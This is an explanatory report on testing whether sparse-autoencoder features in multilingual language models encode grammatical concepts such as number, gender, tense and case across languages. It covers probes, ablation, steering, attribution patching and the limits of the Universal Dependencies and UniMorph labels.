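# Validating claims that a sparse-autoencoder feature encodes a cross-lingual grammatical concept

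## What the claim says and what tools are used to test it

Large language models write grammatical text in dozens of languages. A model could represent the plural separately for each language or use one internal representation for all of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, have investigated this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction, together with its strength on a given input, is a feature. Some features appear to represent a grammatical concept across many languages.

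In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) reported such a case from their study of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They found that feature 22860 is among the most influential features for grammatical gender in all 15 of the studied languages that mark gender on their words. They measured influence by how much each feature affects a set of small classifiers that they had trained to predict gender from the model's internal state. By itself, then, the finding doesn't show that the model has one representation of gender and relies on it in every language. Brinkmann and colleagues add that some features with a large effect on these classifiers seemed to have no similar effect on the text the model generates.

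### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B). The model passes these vectors, its activations, through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every token has its own stream, and information crosses between streams only in the model's attention sublayers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) explains this in detail, using the small model Pythia-70m. To continue "The men in the park" with "are", a model has to carry the plurality of "men" to the stream of "park", where it predicts the next word.

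It is hard to find "plural" in a single entry of the vector, which Brinkmann and colleagues call a neuron, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. Brinkmann and colleagues cite earlier work on a small language model in which one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One reason a neuron can take part in several concepts is that the same information can be expressed in different coordinates. Solinsky and Pakhomov imagine a network with three-number activations that stores "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). A change of coordinates could turn these into (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1). If the steps around them are linear and change to match, the network behaves exactly as before, but every neuron now takes part in all three concepts. Another reason is superposition, in which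 a model encodes more features than its vectors have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

Neurons tend to mix concepts, but there are exceptions. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) identifies individual neurons in Pythia-1b that promote or suppress plural verb forms, and others that promote or suppress singular ones.

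An SAE gives up the assumption that concepts lie along the axes and learns its own directions. It splits an activation vector x as follows:

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + ε(x)

The vector b is the same for every input. Each vᵢ is the direction of one feature, a vector of length one with as many entries as x. The number fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation, or strength, on this input, and the feature "fires" when fᵢ(x) is above zero. Σᵢ sums over the dictionary, the full set of features the SAE has learned. The reconstruction error, ε(x), is the part of x that the other terms don't reproduce.

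Brinkmann and colleagues made their dictionaries eight times as wide as the activation vector, which gives 32,768 features for Llama-3-8B. Only a small share of features fires on any one token. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes hundreds firing out of 10,000 to 100,000 in the SAEs it uses.

In a toy example with two-number activations, let b = (0, 1) and let the dictionary hold v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8). For x = (5.1, 4.9), the SAE might output f₁ = 2, f₂ = 0 and f₃ = 5. Then b + 2v₁ + 5v₃ = (5, 5), and the error is (0.1, −0.1). But b + 5v₁ + 4v₂ is also (5, 5), with the same error and the same number of active features. So a good reconstruction does not determine which features "really" make up the activation.

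Lamsiyah and colleagues also note that low reconstruction error across a whole dictionary does not guarantee that its learned directions are the intended concepts. Training rewards low error and few active features, but does not test whether features match grammatical concepts. A person names a feature "plural" after looking at where it fires.

### Grammatical concepts in three languages

A grammatical concept is a variable, such as number, that takes values, such as plural. Number distinguishes one from more than one. Gender sorts nouns and pronouns into classes such as masculine and feminine, tense places an event in time, and case shows a noun's role in the sentence. English, Turkish and Arabic belong to three language families and express these concepts in quite different ways.

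| Concept | English | Turkish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | house, houses | ev, evler | bayt, buyūt |
| Gender | he, she (pronouns only) | none; *o* covers "he", "she" and "it" | kātib, kātiba ("writer", masculine and feminine) |
| Tense | comes, came | geliyor, geldi ("is coming", "came") | yaktubu, kataba ("he writes", "he wrote") |
| Case | he, him (pronouns only) | ev, evden ("house", "from the house") | baytun, baytan ("a house" as subject, as object) |

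Turkish adds endings in sequence, so *evlerden* ("from the houses") has a plural ending followed by a case ending. Arabic often forms a plural by changing the vowels inside the word. A feature that fires on English *houses*, Turkish *evler* and Arabic *buyūt* is very unlikely to be responding to a shared string of letters, which is why dissimilar languages make a better test than closely related ones. Arabic also has a separate form for exactly two, so its plural normally starts at three. "Plural" therefore doesn't always cover the same cases across languages, and this problem carries over into the annotations researchers rely on.

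Many tests use agreement, where one word takes a form that matches another. In "the dogs bark", the verb agrees with its subject in number.

### Probes, interventions and minimal pairs

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a grammatical label, such as "plural", from a model's activations. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain information about the label. The probe is separate from the model and plays no part in generating text.

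To ablate a feature, a researcher sets its activation to zero or another reference value and runs the rest of the model from the altered state. In the toy case, setting the first feature to zero subtracts 2v₁ from x, which gives (3.1, 4.9) and leaves the error and the other features unchanged. The researcher then measures the effect on a probe's predictions or on the words and probabilities the model produces.

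Steering raises a feature's activation, or fixes it at a high value, to shift the output, for instance from singular to plural verbs. Brinkmann and colleagues set the chosen feature to a multiple of the highest activation they had recorded for it. They note that steering usually requires values outside the range that ordinary text produces.

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the grammatical value being tested, such as singular or plural. "The parent near the cars" takes "was", and "The parents near the cars" takes "were". Brinkmann and colleagues built similar pairs in French (*Le docteur est*, *Les docteurs sont*), German and Turkish. Because the rest of the sentence stays constant, the researcher can attribute a difference in the model's state or output to number.

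### Four claims about one feature

"This feature encodes the plural across languages" can mean at least four things. The detection claim is that the feature fires when the concept is present. The sharing claim is that it does so in many languages. The use claim is that the model also relies on the feature in each of those languages, and the invariance claim is that the feature's role is the same in all of them. Each claim includes the one before it, so evidence against a weaker claim also counts against the stronger ones, but evidence for a weaker claim does not establish them.

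The distinction between detection and use has a philosophical basis in Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, which sets out three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property: the pattern bears information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can in principle misrepresent the property. A probe can test the first criterion, but testing the second requires an intervention and a specified task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the definition to tasks makes it less general and so less explanatory. The tie is still useful for interpreting experiments, because an ablation that disrupts verb agreement shows that the model relies on the feature for agreement but doesn't test whether it relies on it for translation.

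Suppose someone names a feature P "plural", and it fires on 950 of 1,000 English plural nouns and 30 of 1,000 singular ones. These invented figures support a detection claim for English, but further English data could overturn it. If P fired just as readily on "bus", "glass" and "runs", it would be tracking a final *s*, and it would have fired on few of the singular nouns because few of them ended in *s*.

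P also fires on Turkish plurals such as *evler*, which suggests that the two languages share the feature. But suppose a fuller count shows that P fires on only 480 of 1,000 Turkish plural nouns. It then misses more than half of them, and the claim that it detects the plural in both languages fails. A weaker claim, that P fires more often on plurals than on singulars in both languages, may well still hold, so researchers have to say beforehand what miss rate they will accept. The model may still represent the plurals that P misses, because the SAE may have divided the concept among several narrower features, of which P is only one. This is called feature splitting.

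Suppose a feature P fires on nearly every plural noun in both English and Turkish. To test the use claim, a researcher deletes P and checks the verbs. If the model starts writing "the dogs barks" in English but Turkish agreement stays intact, the result refutes the claim that Turkish agreement depends on P, however reliably P fires there. Because a third-person Turkish verb can omit its plural ending even when the subject is plural, the test must use sentences in which the undisturbed model clearly favours the ending. The result still doesn't prove that the model doesn't use P in Turkish. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model may have redundant pathways, which can let it lose a feature it uses without any visible change.

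Real features can also fire on a concept without the model using them for it. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that in Pythia-70m, more features fire on English plural nouns than affect the verb when altered. They also found a feature that strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs when they raised its value at the last word before the main verb in sentences like "The men that the dog sees". But its ordinary values in such sentences followed the number of the nearer noun, "dog", so they concluded that the model does not use this feature to make the verb agree with "men". To support a claim that the model uses it, a feature must therefore take the right values without intervention, as well as pass an output test.

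Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested whether models use the features that recur across languages. They studied features that seem to start translation. In Gemma 2, they found 22 features that recurred in all four settings, which varied the language of the instruction, the source and the target. They then doubled each feature's activation and, separately, set it to zero. Only one feature had consistent effects. Doubling it raised COMET, an automatic score of translation quality, by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and zeroing it lowered the score in every setting, though by only half a point in one. The same procedure on Gemma 3 also gave 22 recurring features and one with consistent effects. These results suggest that recurrence is weak evidence of use, though the ratio may be different for grammatical concepts such as number or gender.

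Under the invariance claim, P should fire on the same cases and have the same effect in every language that marks the plural and that the model handles well, not just in a fixed list of languages. A single language added later can refute this. Suppose P has passed in fifteen languages but does not fire on Swahili plurals such as *watoto* ("children"), which the model uses correctly. The sharing and use claims still hold for the first fifteen, but the invariance claim is false. Very unequal effects would also refute it, for instance if ablating P caused errors in 40% of plural verbs in English but 5% in Turkish.

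Evidence from successful tests accumulates slowly. If P fails in one language out of ten, there is still about a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) that fifteen languages drawn at random will all pass. Researchers rarely draw languages at random, and closely related languages add little evidence, as when a feature that has passed in Spanish and Italian is then tested in Portuguese.

### What "language-agnostic" can mean

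Writers use "language-agnostic" and similar terms to mean sharing, use or invariance, often without saying which. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) audits features that are active in at least four of six languages just before a model gives its answer, and calls some of them "language-invariant". In this report's terms, that is a sharing claim, and a feature can meet it while inactive in two of the six languages. Several of these features fire on full stops and colons. The paper attributes their constancy to the final answers always being numbers, so the constancy may reflect the format of the task more than anything about language.

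Nguyen and colleagues call their one surviving feature in each model "language-agnostic", by which they mean something closer to use. They base this on interventions in 23 settings built from six languages, some without English, which is much better evidence than recurrence. The one exception in Gemma 3 is translation from Arabic to English with an Arabic instruction, where neither doubling nor zeroing the feature had the expected effect. Someone claiming invariance would have to explain this exception, while someone claiming only use could exclude that setting.

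*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) provides a third kind of evidence. Suppressing the features shared by all 15 of its languages in Llama 3.2 1B raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fairly evenly across the languages. These features evidently contribute to prediction in every language, but the result doesn't show what they contribute, because perplexity rises whether the damage is to grammatical number, punctuation or something else. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore call for a more specific test of whether matched features preserve both a stated linguistic contrast and the effect of an intervention on it across languages.

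By the same standard, the ranking of feature 22860 supports the claim that 15 languages share a feature for gender. It shows that the probes for all 15 rely on the same direction, which is a good reason to run output tests on it.

### Reading and editing multilingual models

There are too many features to inspect by hand, so researchers usually have another language model write a short description of each from the examples that activate it most strongly. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested such descriptions on Serbian, which has two native scripts. It found that they can fail systematically on less-represented languages and scripts, and that the descriptions contain no sign of the failure. If a feature described as "plural" from English text does not activate on a Serbian sentence, someone monitoring it could therefore wrongly conclude that the sentence contains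 no plural.

When editing a model, it matters whether a change made in one language also affects others. Brinkmann and colleagues expect that some edits will carry over, and they point to earlier work in which training a model against toxic output in a single language also reduced toxicity in other languages. If a use claim holds, one edit can change the model's behavior in several languages, and an edit meant only for English will also alter its Turkish. If only a sharing claim holds, the edit may do nothing in Turkish. The SAE's training data may also limit edits across languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that an SAE trained only on English text mostly captures what is frequent in English, which makes steering in other languages brittle.

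Brinkmann and colleagues also warn that a shared representation in a model trained mostly on English may carry English patterns of usage into languages with different ones, because languages vary in how they distribute the same grammatical category and in its social meanings.

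## What Universal Dependencies and UniMorph labels measure

To count how often a feature fires on Turkish or Arabic plurals, researchers first need to know which words are plural. They usually take these labels from two public resources. Universal Dependencies (UD) is a collection of treebanks, texts in which annotators have marked the grammar of every sentence. UniMorph is a collection of tables that list the inflected forms of words. Each resource uses one set of labels for all its languages, but what a given label covers can differ a good deal between languages.

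### How the two schemes work

*Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes three layers of annotation: the division of text into words, the grammar of each word, and the syntactic relations between words. Grammatical labels such as "plural" belong to the second layer. Universal Dependencies and UniMorph provide roughly the following for the sentence "The girls thanked her".

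| Word | Part of speech | UD labels | UniMorph entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | article | Definite=Def, PronType=Art | none |
| girls | noun | Number=Plur | N;PL |
| thanked | verb | Mood=Ind, Tense=Past, VerbForm=Fin | V;PST or V.PTCP;PST |
| her | pronoun | Case=Acc, Gender=Fem, Number=Sing, Person=3, PronType=Prs | none |

A UD label joins a concept and a value with an equals sign, as New Languages for NLP's *Universal features* describes. UD's documentation calls these labels "features", but they are unrelated to SAE features.

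UD annotators label each word in the context of its sentence, so each occurrence of *thanked* gets a single analysis. UniMorph lists forms without sentences, so it includes every analysis a form allows. For *thanked*, these include the past tense, as in "she thanked them", and the participle, as in "she has thanked them".

*Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology* (McCarthy, Silfverberg and colleagues, 2018) compares the two designs. UD grew from the bottom up. A concept enters the shared inventory once several treebanks use it, and until then it stays language-specific. UniMorph's designers worked from the top down, surveying the linguistic literature and arriving at at least 212 values, including 23 noun classes found in Bantu languages. UniMorph's tables came from Wiktionary and in 2018 covered only nouns, verbs and adjectives, which is why *the* and *her* have no entry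 above.

Both resources keep growing. The May 2026 release of Universal Dependencies has 2.3 million sentences and 38 million words (Zeman, 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*). The previous release had 339 treebanks in 186 languages, compared with 102 in 60 languages for version 2.1 in November 2017 (Universal Dependencies, *Download UD treebanks*). Brinkmann and colleagues took their 23 languages from version 2.1, so repeating their study on current data could give somewhat different results for that reason alone. *UniMorph 4.0* added 66 languages and filled in some missing gender information.

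### Converting one scheme into the other

McCarthy and colleagues also wrote a program that converts UD labels into UniMorph ones. It starts from a list of 140 paired values, such as Number=Sing and SG. For every word in both resources, they checked whether the full set of converted values appeared in UniMorph's table. A single wrong or missing value counted as a failure.

The match rate with the list alone averaged about 14% across the 27 languages that had enough words in common (counting the two written forms of Norwegian separately). Correction rules for individual languages raised the average to 64%. The rate rose from 17% to 98% for Spanish and from 0% to 65% for Turkish, but it stayed below 1% for Irish because UD marks the gender of Irish nouns while UniMorph marks their case.

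Some of the initial mismatch is harmless, as when one resource marks something that the other leaves implicit, but other differences change which words count as examples of a value. UD labels the Spanish verb *mandaba* ("I, he or she commanded") as Tense=Imp (imperfect), while UniMorph labels it as past tense and imperfective aspect. Aspect is whether a verb presents an event as a completed whole (perfective) or as ongoing or repeated (imperfective). A search for Spanish words labelled PST in UniMorph therefore includes *mandaba*, but a search for Tense=Past in UD does not. Brinkmann and colleagues took their sentences from UD but describe the labels as those of the UniMorph schema, so it is unclear whether their past-tense data includes Spanish imperfects.

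Labeling errors matter most when they follow a pattern. McCarthy and colleagues found the Spanish verb *vas* ("you go") labeled feminine and plural because it ends like many feminine plural nouns. A probe trained on enough errors of this kind will learn spelling patterns rather than grammatical categories.

### One label, different contents

In English, Gender=Fem appears on pronouns such as *her* and almost always refers to someone female. In French, it appears on nouns and adjectives, including words for objects, such as *table*. Brinkmann and colleagues note that the same noun often has different genders even in related languages. For example, milk is masculine in French (*le lait*) and feminine in Spanish (*la leche*). A feature that represents female people could therefore match the English labels well and still match some of the French ones, such as the label on *mère* ("mother"). Words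 like *la sentinelle* ("the sentry") help distinguish this feature from one that follows grammatical gender, because the noun stays feminine when the sentry is a man. A feature that fires on both *sentinelle* and *table* follows grammatical gender, while one that fires only on words for women and girls represents something about people, so "grammatical gender across languages" is the wrong name for it.

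Number has a similar problem in Turkish. Under the Turkish guidelines of Universal Dependencies, *üç elma* ("three apples") contains a singular noun, because a Turkish noun takes no plural ending after a numeral. In *kitap okuyacaklar* ("they will read books"), *kitap* has no plural ending either. Sağ (2021), in *Bare singulars and singularity in Turkish*, finds that unmarked nouns are neutral as to number in several positions, including as objects without a case ending. The labels don't record this neutrality. According to Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*, all 5,813 nouns in the Turkish-PUD treebank are labelled either singular or plural. A feature that stands for "more than one" should fire on the word for apples in both English and Turkish, but the Turkish labels would count this as an error, while a feature that only detects the Turkish plural ending would get a perfect score.

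Tense labels in Universal Dependencies (UD) describe single words, so they miss tenses that a language builds from several words. UD's *Tense* page for an earlier English treebank lists only two values, Past and Pres. "Will come" therefore has no future label, and in "I had been there" both *had* and *been* are labeled Past. Portuguese can express "had been" in one word, *estivera*, which has its own label, Tense=Pqp, in the UD version 1 guidelines. UD's *Tense* page for current English data also applies Past to every past participle, so *eaten* is Past even in "the cake will be eaten tomorrow".

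The values that contrast with Past also vary. In Uralic languages such as Finnish, Pres normally means "not past" and includes the future, according to Universal Dependencies' *Tense* page for that family. The *Treebank Statistics* page for Spanish-PUD lists separate values for future, imperfect, past and present. Annotators also have to choose whether to label tense by form or by meaning. The Czech verb *vysvětlíme* has a present-tense form, but *Meet UD_Czech-PDTC* (2026) translates it as "we will explain".

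Past tense and perfective aspect are particularly easy to confuse. Universal Dependencies' *Tense* page for Middle Persian glosses Past as past tense or perfective aspect. In Spanish, UD labels the imperfect separately, so Past mostly covers completed events, and a feature for perfective aspect may fit the labels better than a true past-tense feature would. A past-tense feature should fire on Spanish *mandaba*, which is past but not perfective. It should not fire on Mandarin *chīle* ("eat" with a marker of completion) in *míngtiān wǒ chīle fàn jiù lái* ("tomorrow I'll come once I've eaten"), where the verb is perfective but not past. A perfective feature should do the reverse.

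Brinkmann and colleagues point out that Finnish has many more cases than German. German uses the dative in *in dem Haus* ("in the house"), where Finnish has a special case for being inside something (*talossa*). Cases with the same name can also be used differently across languages. A direct object in German is normally accusative, whether it is "the book" or "a book". Turkish uses its accusative ending for a specific book (*kitabı okudu*, "she read the book") and usually omits it otherwise (*kitap okudu*). If a feature represents "direct object", the Turkish accusative labels will make it look unreliable.

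Some word forms are ambiguous without context. *Mandaba* can be first or third person, and UniMorph lists it under both. *Refrescante* ("refreshing") has the same form in the masculine and the feminine. McCarthy and colleagues show a phrase in two languages where annotators marked the word as masculine in Portuguese, to match its noun, but left its gender unmarked in the other language. Models like Llama process text only from left to right, so they can lack context that annotators used. In "The sheep were grazing", an annotator sees *were* and labels *sheep* as plural, but nothing up to and including *sheep* reveals the number to the model, so it isn't evidence against a plural feature if the feature doesn't activate there.

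A label may be missing because the language lacks the category, as Turkish lacks grammatical gender, or because annotators left it out. McCarthy and colleagues found that annotators omit values they take for granted, such as active voice, and that these omissions differ between languages. Word-level labels also fit badly where an expression spans several words, as in Persian *latme zadan* ("to damage"), whose two parts can stand far apart in a sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues kept only concepts with annotations in at least six languages, and the number of languages varies with the concept. A gender feature shared by "all 15 languages" has therefore passed in all the languages that had usable gender labels, and the result provides no evidence either way about Turkish or any other language without them.

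### Do languages share categories at all?

These mismatches might be flaws in the annotation, or the languages might have no common category to annotate. Haspelmath (2010) argues in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies* that every grammatical category belongs to a single language. Linguists identify a category by tests, such as which endings a word takes, and the tests available in one language are often missing in another. No principle determines which tests should count. Haspelmath therefore thinks nobody can resolve disputes such as whether Thai *dii* ("good") is a verb or an adjective.

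Haspelmath proposes a separate set of tools for comparing languages, called comparative concepts. As a comparative concept, a "future tense" is a grammatical marker associated with the verb that has future time as one of its prominent meanings. Spanish *vendrá* and Lezgian *qweda* (both "will come") fit this definition. But only the Spanish form can also express probability, and only the Lezgian form can also express habit, so Haspelmath treats them as two categories that match one concept. Linguists invent comparative concepts for their own purposes. Speakers do not have these concepts in their heads, and a concept can be useful or useless but not right or wrong.

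Haspelmath's opponents hold that languages select from a common stock of categories, such as dative case or future tense. Some believe that this stock is innate, and others assume only that it applies across languages. In *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, Reiner argues that comparative concepts are cross-linguistic categories, and explicitly defines what it means for a language to instantiate one.

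The sentence "this feature encodes past tense across languages" means different things on the two views. If a common category exists, the feature either tracks it or doesn't, and a failure in one language points to a defect in the feature, the SAE or the labels. On Haspelmath's view, English, Spanish and Turkish each have their own Past, and there is no common category for the feature to encode. The sentence can then mean only that the feature fires on the forms in each language that meet some definition supplied by the researcher. "A verb form whose main use is to place an event before the moment of speaking" would include *mandaba* and exclude *chīle*. An invariance claim would cover only the uses named in the definition, since the forms differ in their other uses.

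Finding a shared feature would not refute Haspelmath, whose argument concerns languages and their speakers. A model that learns dozens of languages at once may group forms that a speaker of one language never has reason to compare. Haspelmath also concedes that learners of different languages could conceivably arrive at the same categories because they are so useful. Whichever side is right, it is better to state the definition when testing a feature, so that other researchers know which words to try. UniMorph's designers have partly followed this advice by not regularly labeling a dative case for nouns, because the Russian, Korean and Turkish datives share a name but differ in many of their uses.

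### What else a treebank label goes along with

Even where a label means the same thing in every treebank, the treebanks differ in the kind of text they contain, their size and how they were annotated. Universal Dependencies includes Afrikaans government documents, Chinese patent applications, essays by learners of Chinese, and an Ancient Greek treebank made up of the New Testament and parts of Herodotus. One treebank of Swiss German dialects has 100 sentences, while the Basque treebank has 8,993. Some teams annotated by hand, while others used rules to convert older treebanks automatically.

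How often each value of a label occurs depends on the texts in the treebank. In the Swedish-Talbanken treebank, 13% of the verbs with a tense label are past, according to its *Treebank Statistics*. In a Classical Armenian treebank that contains the Gospels and part of a history, the figure is 68%, according to its *Treebank Statistics*. Always guessing "present" would label 87% of those Swedish verbs correctly, so a probe with 87% accuracy there may have learned nothing about tense.

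Genre can also make a feature seem to encode a grammatical concept across languages when it doesn't. Suppose that in each of ten languages, most past verbs come from stories and most present verbs from legal texts. A storytelling feature would predict past tense in all ten and look like a cross-lingual past-tense feature, but it would fail on past verbs in contracts. UD's parallel treebanks (PUD) don't solve this problem. They contain the same sentences in many languages, which removes genre differences between languages, but translation preserves any link between tense and genre within those sentences.

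A probe that classifies whole sentences could score well just by estimating their length. If one word in ten is plural, and plurals fall at random, 41% of five-word sentences contain a plural, compared with 93% of 25-word sentences. Brinkmann and colleagues sum the activations of all tokens in a sentence before classifying it, which makes length easy to estimate. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing sentences with and without the grammatical value that match in length and source.

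### Generating the contrast instead

In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset that avoids many of these confounds. They extracted simple clauses with a subject, a verb and an object from UD treebanks in English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Thai. They then generated past, present and future versions of each clause, using existing conjugation software for six of the languages and their own rules for Hindi and Thai. The dataset has 18,580 training examples and 4,646 test examples.

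Every clause occurs in all three tenses, so the tenses are equally common and topic and genre can't predict them. The dataset has one version with time expressions, such as "yesterday", "usually" or "tomorrow", and one without, so researchers can check whether a probe or feature depends on these words.

The sentences from Tumurchuluun and colleagues are often unnatural. One English set begins with "We lacked sufficient information of an investigation", and one German set with *Sie hatte eine Länge von Metern* ("She had a length of metres"). The German version with time expressions opens with *Gestern, hatte sie*, where standard German has no comma. The researchers acknowledge that their sentences may not reflect natural use of tense and that the rules for Hindi and Thai add some noise. A feature that separates the tenses in these sentences must still be checked on ordinary treebank sentences.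 The two sources complement each other because treebank text is natural but its topics are uncontrolled.

Generating the clauses also doesn't isolate tense completely. The English verb *lack* has the same form in "we lack" and "we will lack", so a probe can identify the future from the presence of *will*. In German, the main verb moves to the end of the clause in the future (*Sie wird eine Länge von Metern haben*), so a probe can also use the verb's position. Tumurchuluun and colleagues suspect this difference in word order is the main reason English future features failed to steer German.

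The choice of languages also limits what a positive result would show. Seven of the eight are Indo-European. The eighth, Thai, has no tense inflection and uses time expressions and particles such as *láew* ("already") and *jà* ("will") instead. A Thai "past" sentence without a time expression can therefore differ from its present version only by a particle. Because *láew* marks completion, a feature that fires on such a sentence may again be responding to perfective aspect.

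## Selecting features with probes

Treebank labels mark which words are plural, but a researcher has to find which of an SAE's tens of thousands of features respond to plural words. Brinkmann and colleagues ranked the features by their effect on probes. Every feature they report as multilingual comes from this ranking, so any bias in it affects their later results.

### The procedure step by step

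The 23 languages in the study are those in the training data of Aya-23-8B. Fifteen are Indo-European, and the other eight are Arabic, Chinese, Hebrew, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese. Brinkmann and colleagues ran the model on each treebank sentence and recorded the activations at the end of layer 16, halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. They then summed the vectors of all the tokens to get one vector s per sentence.

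They fitted a logistic regression to these vectors for each combination of concept and language. For the plural, such a probe consists of a weight vector w and a constant c, and it computes

logit = w · s + c

Here w · s means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive logit means the probe predicts that the sentence contains a plural, and a higher logit means a more confident prediction.

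Separately, they trained a Gated SAE on activations from the same layer, using 250 million tokens of The Pile, a mostly English text collection. Training an ordinary SAE penalises the total strength of all features, which keeps few features active but also makes those features weaker than they should be. A Gated SAE avoids this weakening by computing whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires.

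The SAE was tested outside English by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measuring how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. A score of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the model predicts as badly as it does with the activations set to zero. The SAE for Llama-3-8B scored 0.93 in English and French, 0.85 in Turkish and 0.81 in Chinese.

Finally, they ranked the features for each concept and language by attribution patching and kept the top 32, about one in a thousand. They kept so few because a few features accounted for most of the effect on the probe, while many others had weak effects. But they used the same cut-off for every concept and language. If a language has only five strong plural features, the other 27 on its list are weak, yet they count as much as the strong ones when the researchers compare languages.

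### What the attribution score measures

The direct way to measure a feature's effect is to change its activation and run the model again, once for each of the 32,768 features. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It needs a score m that the researcher cares about, a "clean" input, and a "patch" input that supplies reference values:

effect of feature i ≈ (∂m/∂fᵢ) × (fᵢ,patch − fᵢ,clean)

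The first factor is the slope, or how fast m changes with the feature's activation on the clean input. The second is the size of the change in activation. Usually m is the difference between the model's logits for two next words, such as "barks" and "bark", so the slope depends on every layer between the feature and the output. The estimate therefore reflects what the model does with the feature.

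Brinkmann and colleagues used the probe's logit as m instead, and this simplifies the slope considerably. Inserting the SAE's decomposition of a single token's activation x into the probe gives

w · x + c = w · b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)(w · vᵢ) + w · ε(x) + c

If the error term stays fixed, raising fᵢ by 1 raises the logit by w · vᵢ, whatever the other features are doing. The effect is therefore

effect of feature i = (w · vᵢ) × (fᵢ,patch − fᵢ,clean)

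When a sentence is represented by the sum of its tokens' activations, the second factor is the change in the feature's total activation over all tokens. The estimate is exact here because the logit is linear in the activations. Brinkmann and colleagues used a more accurate version of attribution patching, which adds up the slopes at ten points between the two inputs. With a linear probe at the SAE's own layer, all ten slopes are the same, so this version ranks the features the same way as ordinary attribution patching.

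The toy activation from earlier had v₁ = (1, 0) with strength 2 and v₃ = (0.6, 0.8) with strength 5. Suppose a probe has w = (2, −1). Then w · v₁ = 2 and w · v₃ = 0.4, so setting the first feature to zero lowers the logit by 4, and setting the third to zero lowers it by 2. The first feature ranks higher although it is less active. But the SAE could have represented the same activation as 5v₁ + 4v₂, with v₂ = (0, 1). Then the first and second features contribute 10 and −4 to the logit, and the third doesn't appear. The ranking depends on which decomposition the SAE learned, even when the model and the probe stay the same.

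This calculation does not use layers 17 to 32, so randomizing their weights would not change any feature's score. When Brinkmann and colleagues describe features as causally relevant at this stage, they therefore mean causally relevant to the probe's output.

A feature can get a large probe weight without carrying information about grammatical number. Suppose one feature is active for plurals and for sports reports, and another only for sports reports. A probe can subtract the second from the first to isolate the plural. The second feature then gets a large negative weight and can rank high, although it is unrelated to number.

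The probe learns from the full activation, including the reconstruction error ε(x), so the ranking can't attribute the term w · ε(x) to any feature. Since the SAE reconstructs Chinese less well than English, a Chinese probe may rely more on information that the ranking leaves out.

### What a sum over the sentence contains

"The dogs chased the cat" contains a plural noun and a singular one, so it is a positive example for both plural and singular. A probe trained on summed activations learns whether a sentence contains a plural, but not where. Summing also hides which kind of word carries the information. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about averages over a text, which can't distinguish a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs. In Spanish *las casas blancas* ("the white houses"), all three words are marked plural, while in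 English only the noun is. The probes for the two languages may therefore rely on different words.

Sentence length helps to predict plurals, and it affects the logit through the vector b. A sentence of n tokens contains n copies of b, so the logit includes n(w · b), and a probe can use length by learning a w for which w · b is positive. The vector b isn't a feature and can't appear in the ranking, but features for commas and conjunctions also become more active overall as sentences get longer. Suppose a comma feature has w · v = 0.3 and fires with strength 2 on each of five commas, contributing 3 to the logit. A plural-noun feature with w · v = 1 that fires once with strength 2.5 contributes only 2.5. The comma feature ranks higher, and since most of the 23 languages use commas, it may also appear to be shared across languages.

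Dividing the sum by the number of tokens removes the n copies of b but dilutes the signal. A single plural noun contributes a fifth of the average in a five-token sentence, but only a 25th in a 25-token sentence. Tumurchuluun and colleagues avoided both problems by using only the activation of the main verb. The main verb suits a tense probe, but a gender or case probe would need other words.

### Other ways to choose features

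A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most k units. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it to find neurons in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and other researchers have since applied it to SAE features. With k = 1, the aim is to find the single best detector. For larger k, trying every combination becomes impractical, as 32,768 features form about 537 million pairs. Researchers therefore score the features first, for example by the difference in mean activation between positive and negative examples, or by their weights in a probe whose training penalises large weights. They then train a new probe on the k best. The weakness is that if two features fire on mostly the same plurals, the second adds little and may be left out, even if it is the one that also works in Turkish.

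A sparse probe's errors can indicate what the selected unit represents. Gurnee and colleagues compare precision, the share of predicted positives that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives that the probe detects. Low precision with high recall suggests that the unit represents something broader than the label, such as groups of any kind when the label is plural nouns, or that it responds to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that it represents something narrower, such as plural animals.

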